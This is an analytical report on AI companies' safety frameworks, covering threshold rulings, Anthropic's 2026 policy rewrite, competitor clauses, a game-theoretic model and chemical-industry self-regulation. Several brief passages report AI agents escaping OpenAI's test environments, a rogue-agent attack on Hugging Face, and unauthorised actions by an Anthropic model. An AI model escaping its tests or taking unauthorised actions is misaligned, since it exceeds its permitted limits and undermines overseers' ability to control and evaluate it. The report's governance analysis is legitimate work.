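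The public record contains some hints that companies' readiness affects when they say a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed one when it had the required safeguards ready. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in the same post in which it announced that its safeguards were sufficient. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold on automated research, while admitting that this was hard to rule out. These cases also fit the more innocent explanation that companies prepare for thresholds they see coming and reach them when they are ready.

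OpenAI's announcement of 7 August doesn't fit the pattern. The company said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating before it had finished the safeguards, a situation in which its own framework called for a halt. But it then interpreted the halt to cover only part of the work, so the admission restricted it much less. It had done something similar in February, when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating and then disputed which safeguards the rating required. Pressure can change how a company interprets a rating without changing the rating itself, and outsiders who watch only the ratings would miss this.

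Better evidence would have to come from several sources. One could be the scores that OpenAI sets in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group can overrule them after considering all the other evidence. If OpenAI published those scores before testing, outsiders could count how often the group departed from them and in which direction. If the group rated a model lower than its scores indicated ten times and never rated one higher, that would be suspicious even if each decision had a good explanation.

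Companies could also give the same results to assessors who don't know what a rating would trigger, or who have no stake in it. METR did something close to this when it concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, while Anthropic thought they hadn't. A series of such disagreements in the same direction would be strong evidence of bias, though a single disagreement about an uncertain question doesn't prove it.

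A company could also retest old models that it once judged to be below a threshold, since researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Some mistakes are inevitable. OpenAI treats any single set of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, so later tests should sometimes find more. It would be suspicious if the mistakes clustered on the thresholds with the most expensive consequences, with few on the others.

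Internal records would be the most direct evidence. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and drafts could show whether anyone changed a conclusion after learning what the company would lose by it. Investigators can demand such records, but the public must rely on companies to release them or staff to describe them.

Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, acknowledging that a model has crossed a threshold triggers less drastic requirements. The change also created a rough, unintended test of whether pressure from the old requirements had distorted the company's judgements. If it had, Anthropic should now acknowledge a crossing on weaker evidence than before. Its models have become more capable since then, so a fair comparison would have to apply the new approach to the old test results.

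## Whether a standard holds when rivals do not follow it

A company that follows a costly safety standard can lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. It may then decide that it can't afford the standard, even if it would gladly follow the standard as long as everyone else did. Anthropic gave a version of this reason in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to hold back models until they were safe enough.

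### A game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies have each published a burdensome standard, and each must decide whether to keep or drop it without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one company gets, in made-up units. The other company faces the same choice.

| | The rival keeps its standard | The rival drops its standard |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps | 3 | −2 |
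| The company drops | 4 | 0 |

If the rival keeps its standard, the company gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops its standard, the company gets 0 by dropping its own and −2 by keeping it. Each company therefore does better by dropping its standard whatever the other does, so both drop and get 0, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept their standards. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

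Now suppose a company loses s points whenever it drops a published standard. A company that drops its standard then scores 4 − s if its rival keeps its own, and −s if the rival drops too. If s is above 1, the company does better by keeping its standard as long as its rival does the same. If s is above 2, it does better by keeping its standard whatever the rival does.

When the penalty s is between 1 and 2, a company's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to keep the standard. If it puts that probability at p, it can expect 5p − 2 from keeping the standard and 4p − s from dropping it, so it should keep the standard when p is greater than 2 − s. With a penalty of 1.8, p must be above 20%, and with a penalty of 1.2, it must be above 80%. Companies that face weaker penalties therefore need better evidence about each other, which outside evaluators could provide.

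Embarrassment, lost staff and fines all add to s. California's fine for breaking a framework is small for a company of this size, so losing staff probably adds more. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He may exaggerate his own company's influence, but AI companies do compete hard for a small number of researchers.

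Real companies also make this choice repeatedly. Suppose each would drop its standard for good after seeing the other do so. A company that drops its standard gains 1 point now and loses 3 in every later round, so even with no penalty it should keep its standard if it values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. This reasoning holds only if the companies can see what their rivals do. It also fails if a company believes, as some people in AI do, that whoever wins this round wins for good.

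### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic described its 2025 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that promise. People still dispute how firm the promise was, but under the new text Anthropic has to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

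Williams and Freund list several other things that the new policy dropped. The old policy set requirements for two levels of ability beyond current models, though it never properly defined the higher ones, while the new policy covers only the next level. The old policy also required an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic now recommends a strong safety argument to the whole industry, at a higher threshold. It also moved protection against government-backed thieves, roughly RAND's Security Level 4, from its own requirements to its recommendations. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explanation.

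Anthropic weakened none of its existing safeguards. It promised to keep them whatever its rivals did, and added the risk reports and the roadmap.

Anthropic was supposed to stop if the risk was high under its old policy. The new policy lets it continue but requires more explanation if it thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies continuing partly by pointing to its competitors. In that case, Anthropic must use its risk report to compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

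Williams and Freund say the change reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals had none. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same safeguards if everyone knew exactly what each company was doing. When nobody knows, the outcome depends on the starting point.

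### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what several companies do and no single company can control it. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, in Anthropic's words "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.

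This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how long the pause lasts and who benefits from it. A company that stops for six weeks will probably keep its researchers and its influence, but one that stops for three years may not. The argument also assumes that the companies that get ahead are less careful than the one that paused. The pause itself also has some value, because an unbuilt model can't do harm. For the argument to hold, Anthropic has to believe that its lost influence would outweigh that benefit.

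Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says its main purpose was to fix flaws in the policy's design, such as goals that nobody could reach and pressure to judge models harmless. He did not think that current AI systems posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. He says much of the rewrite would have been worthwhile even if Anthropic's rivals had behaved better.

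Anthropic could have kept the old policy until a rival forced it to choose. Karnofsky considered this and doesn't think it would clearly have been wrong. But he thought two incompatible plans, one based on what was achievable and the other on what would make the risk low, would confuse staff. He also feared that other companies would learn from a last-minute change to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. They could learn much the same lesson from a company that abandons a promise before it becomes inconvenient, although Anthropic did explain its reasons at length.

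Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to view it more favorably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and fall behind if it ever had to pause. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something in exchange, the option they prefer. They were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

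They also show that Anthropic had other choices, by suggesting smaller promises it could have made whatever its rivals did. One is to require the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. This would be a small burden, and no competitor could gain much from it. The collective action problem is a good reason not to promise a long pause alone, but it doesn't justify avoiding small promises like this one.

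They also worried that companies with frameworks modelled on Anthropic's would copy the looser commitments but not the new reports. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's May 2026 framework has no promise to halt development, but OpenAI retained that promise in its older framework. xAI had loosened its framework before Anthropic did.

### Later versions

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without restoring the old promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) came closest. In April, it added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even in cases that its commitments about competitors don't cover, but this wording doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Anthropic said it was clarifying text that readers had found unclear, and that it had always been free to pause.

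Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also needs the trust's consent when a report relies heavily on comparisons with its rivals, and the trust can now get a second opinion before it decides.

The July revision, version 3.4, changed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic explained that a model would not cross it if AI was greatly speeding up research but the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing. The threshold was meant to capture the start of a runaway acceleration, which the company admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". Some of Anthropic's commitments about competitors apply only to models that reach this threshold, so the change also affects when those commitments take effect.

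Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but another change may come soon. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. In the roadmap, Anthropic reasoned that rules against releasing dangerous models might not be enough if research itself moves too quickly.

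### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax its standard if rivals proceed without similar safeguards. Williams and Freund report that the clause in Anthropic's first policy applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The clause in the second version, from 2024, was much broader. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with commitments that require the company to do more when conditions are favourable.

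| Framework | When the clause applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | A rival has passed, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, and will urge the US government to act |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic is clearly alone in the lead, or all its leading rivals can show that their models are safe | It must delay until it has a strong safety argument (if in the lead) or matches its rivals' safety |
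| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it tells the public, and it stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not specified | Its use of the framework may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |

Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and wouldn't burden Anthropic more than it burdens the rival. It doesn't promise to delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcome the provision because it could encourage companies to compete on safety.

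The clauses differ most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time, and OpenAI's is stricter in that case. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival lacks safeguards before it can lower its own, so it must keep them if it can't find out. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its rivals' safety, and it may go ahead if it has neither.

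Karnofsky defends Anthropic's choice on the grounds that it is very hard to learn what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. If Anthropic had promised to pause unless it could show that its rivals were being careless, he argues, it might have had to make a sacrifice that nobody thought useful. He regards the new commitments mainly as a statement of intentions that could do little good or harm, but he thinks they could help prevent a race to the bottom if every major company took the same approach.

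OpenAI's clause also has a weakness, because it lets the company reduce its safeguards to just above the level of a careless rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on some scale and the rival's rated 4, OpenAI could cut its own to 5, and if the rival then fell to 2, OpenAI could cut to 3. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but once a rival has released a dangerous model, each company can argue that its own model adds little risk, even though the combined increase from several companies may be large.

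Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest because it doesn't set out what evidence the company needs or require a public announcement. An outsider who saw the company fall short of its framework could not easily tell whether it had broken its commitments or was relying on the clause.

In the two-company game, a penalty above 2 for dropping a standard makes a company keep it whatever its rival does. If a competitor clause cancels that penalty once the rival drops its standard, the company does better by dropping its own too, since it gets 0 instead of −2. Two companies that would each have kept their standards without the clause can then both drop them, each citing the other's decision. However, the clause makes a company more likely to publish a strict standard, because the company knows it won't have to follow it alone.

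Anthropic's new commitments soon came close to applying. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said its determination was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. The day before, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

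On the public evidence, neither of Anthropic's two main commitments forced it to wait. The first applies when Anthropic is in the lead. It covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the filing may satisfy half of the condition. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to claim two months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The second commitment requires strong evidence that all of Anthropic's leading rivals can show their models are safe. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, brought six days after the filing over agents that had escaped OpenAI's tests, casts doubt on that.

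### What the rivals want

Karnofsky doesn't think the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity, and that the pause might help them raise money and recruit.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rival holds back, so this alone doesn't refute the comparison. The comparison fits only if the rival would rather both companies held back than neither did. In the game above, both prefer joint restraint, which gives them 3 each. But a company that thinks the dangers are exaggerated, or that is behind and hopes to overtake, may prefer to race. If joint restraint were worth −1 to this company and its other payoffs stayed the same, the penalty for breaking its standard would have to be above 5, rather than above 1, for it to keep the standard when its rival did. Better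 evidence about the rival wouldn't help, because the company already believes that the rival will hold back and plans to take advantage of it.

This distinction affects what would solve the problem. Companies that all want restraint but don't trust each other might solve it with evaluators and conditional promises. Restraining a company that doesn't want restraint would take a large penalty, and probably a law. Anthropic officially describes a collective action problem, which fits either situation, so its policy doesn't show which one the company thinks it is in.

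Karnofsky also argues that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone slow down, because it doesn't seem desperate. A company that had already stopped would have less to offer. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, though he doubted that they existed in early 2026. He says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

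His critics reply that AI companies help to create the political climate they complain about. Officials and voters learn about AI largely from the people who build it, and a pause becomes less likely if those people keep saying it is impossible. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that a company whose incentives force it to give up good safety measures should say so as loudly as it can. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had.

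Anthropic pushed harder later in the year, arguing in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The day before, OpenAI had argued that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules. Amodei has since called for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block the release of an AI model that failed its safety tests. In November he proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and his critics object to statements of this kind.

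One episode supports the critics. In the autumn Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei reports that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. A leading company may therefore be able to create some of the missing political will. But the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents had also alarmed officials by then, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example mattered. Support for a pause may also be harder to win than support for evaluators, because evaluators don't slow companies down very much.

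### What it costs to slow down alone

In the game, a company does worst when it is the only one to keep its standard. In 2026, two leading companies slowed down without a binding agreement that others would too, and neither appears to have suffered much.

OpenAI held back some of its training in August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns.

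Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence about the effects of pausing, because share prices move for many reasons. Investors may have guessed that a company willing to wait already had a strong product, or that its next model must be impressive. But they evidently didn't expect a delay of a few months to ruin the company, which makes Anthropic's argument against acting alone less convincing for short pauses.

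The argument is stronger for long delays. Karnofsky thought the old policy's higher security levels could have required a pause of years, and we can't tell from the events of 2026 how investors, staff or rivals would react to that. He also predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. Anthropic's delays don't clearly refute him, since no rule in its policy seems to have required them. OpenAI's slowdown comes closer to refuting him, because its framework probably contributed to it.

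### Evidence from the chemical industry

Other industries have tried voluntary standards for much longer, and economists have measured the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members agreed to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. For more than a decade, the programme had no compulsory outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that did not follow the codes.

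The chemical companies faced a problem much like the one in the game. All of them benefited if the public trusted the industry, even those that did nothing to earn that trust, so each had a reason to leave the expensive work to the others.

King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), using mandatory federal emissions reports covering about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, adjusted them for each plant's size and type of business, and compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more for their size and line of business were more likely to join. Pollution fell across the industry, but members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

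Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for companies having chosen whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution in the industry was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset roughly four years of that decline. Membership may have reassured regulators and neighbours enough that companies felt less pressure to clean up.

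The same two economists had much more encouraging results on accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about two thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and gets into the news, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people. A voluntary code might then help managers do what they already had good reason to do, but not make them spend money for other people's benefit.

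### Evidence from an audited standard

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. A company that wants the certificate has to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and keep records, and an outside auditor checks that it has done so. The standard doesn't limit how much the company may pollute.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. The certified plants reduced their emissions more, even after the researchers allowed for each plant's past pollution, its compliance record and the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek a certificate. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, published the same year, they found that certified plants also obeyed air pollution law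 better, among about 3,700 facilities. They estimated the average reduction in time spent out of compliance at about 7%, which is useful but modest.

Auditors probably account for some of the difference between this standard and Responsible Care, since an auditor can refuse a certificate and Responsible Care had no comparable check in those years. In the terms of the game, the auditors raised s. But the studies covered different industries, years and measures of success, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule out that well-run plants both pollute less and tend to seek certificates.

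### What carries over to AI

The evidence on ISO 14001 is somewhat encouraging for people who want outside checks on AI companies. Its auditors look mainly at procedures, and the companies they audit pay them. Critics make similar complaints about AI evaluators, whose access depends on the companies' consent. But certified plants did somewhat better, which suggests that a check can help even if it isn't very deep or fully independent. The annual outside review of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures might have a similar, modest effect.

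The chemical companies' record on accidents might also apply to AI companies, but only partly. An AI company has its own reasons to prevent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which brought OpenAI lawsuits and bad publicity. It has less reason to prevent harms that nobody could trace to its models, or to pay for protection against a catastrophe so large that its own losses would be a tiny part of the damage.

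Reporters, former employees and rivals watch each of the few leading AI companies closely, whereas any one of thousands of chemical plants could escape notice. This scrutiny should make it harder to drop a standard quietly. But with so few companies, one that refuses to cooperate can undo the restraint of all the others. Researchers will also never have enough AI companies to repeat these studies, which compared hundreds of members with hundreds of similar outsiders.

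The temptation to drop a standard is probably also greater in AI. A chemical company that saved money on filters gained a slightly better profit margin. Some people at AI companies think the first to automate research could gain a lead that nobody else would ever close, and a company that believes this has much more to gain by dropping its standard.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the economists had comparable data. American law made every large chemical plant report its emissions in the same way, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, which is how the economists found that the programme's members were not improving faster than other companies. AI companies publish much more about safety than chemical companies did, but each chooses its own tests and thresholds. A law that made them all report a few of the same figures, such as how often their agents escaped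 from test environments or how many conversations ran without the required filters, would let outsiders make a similar comparison. Each company could also see whether its rivals were keeping their standards, which in the game can be enough to make it keep its own.
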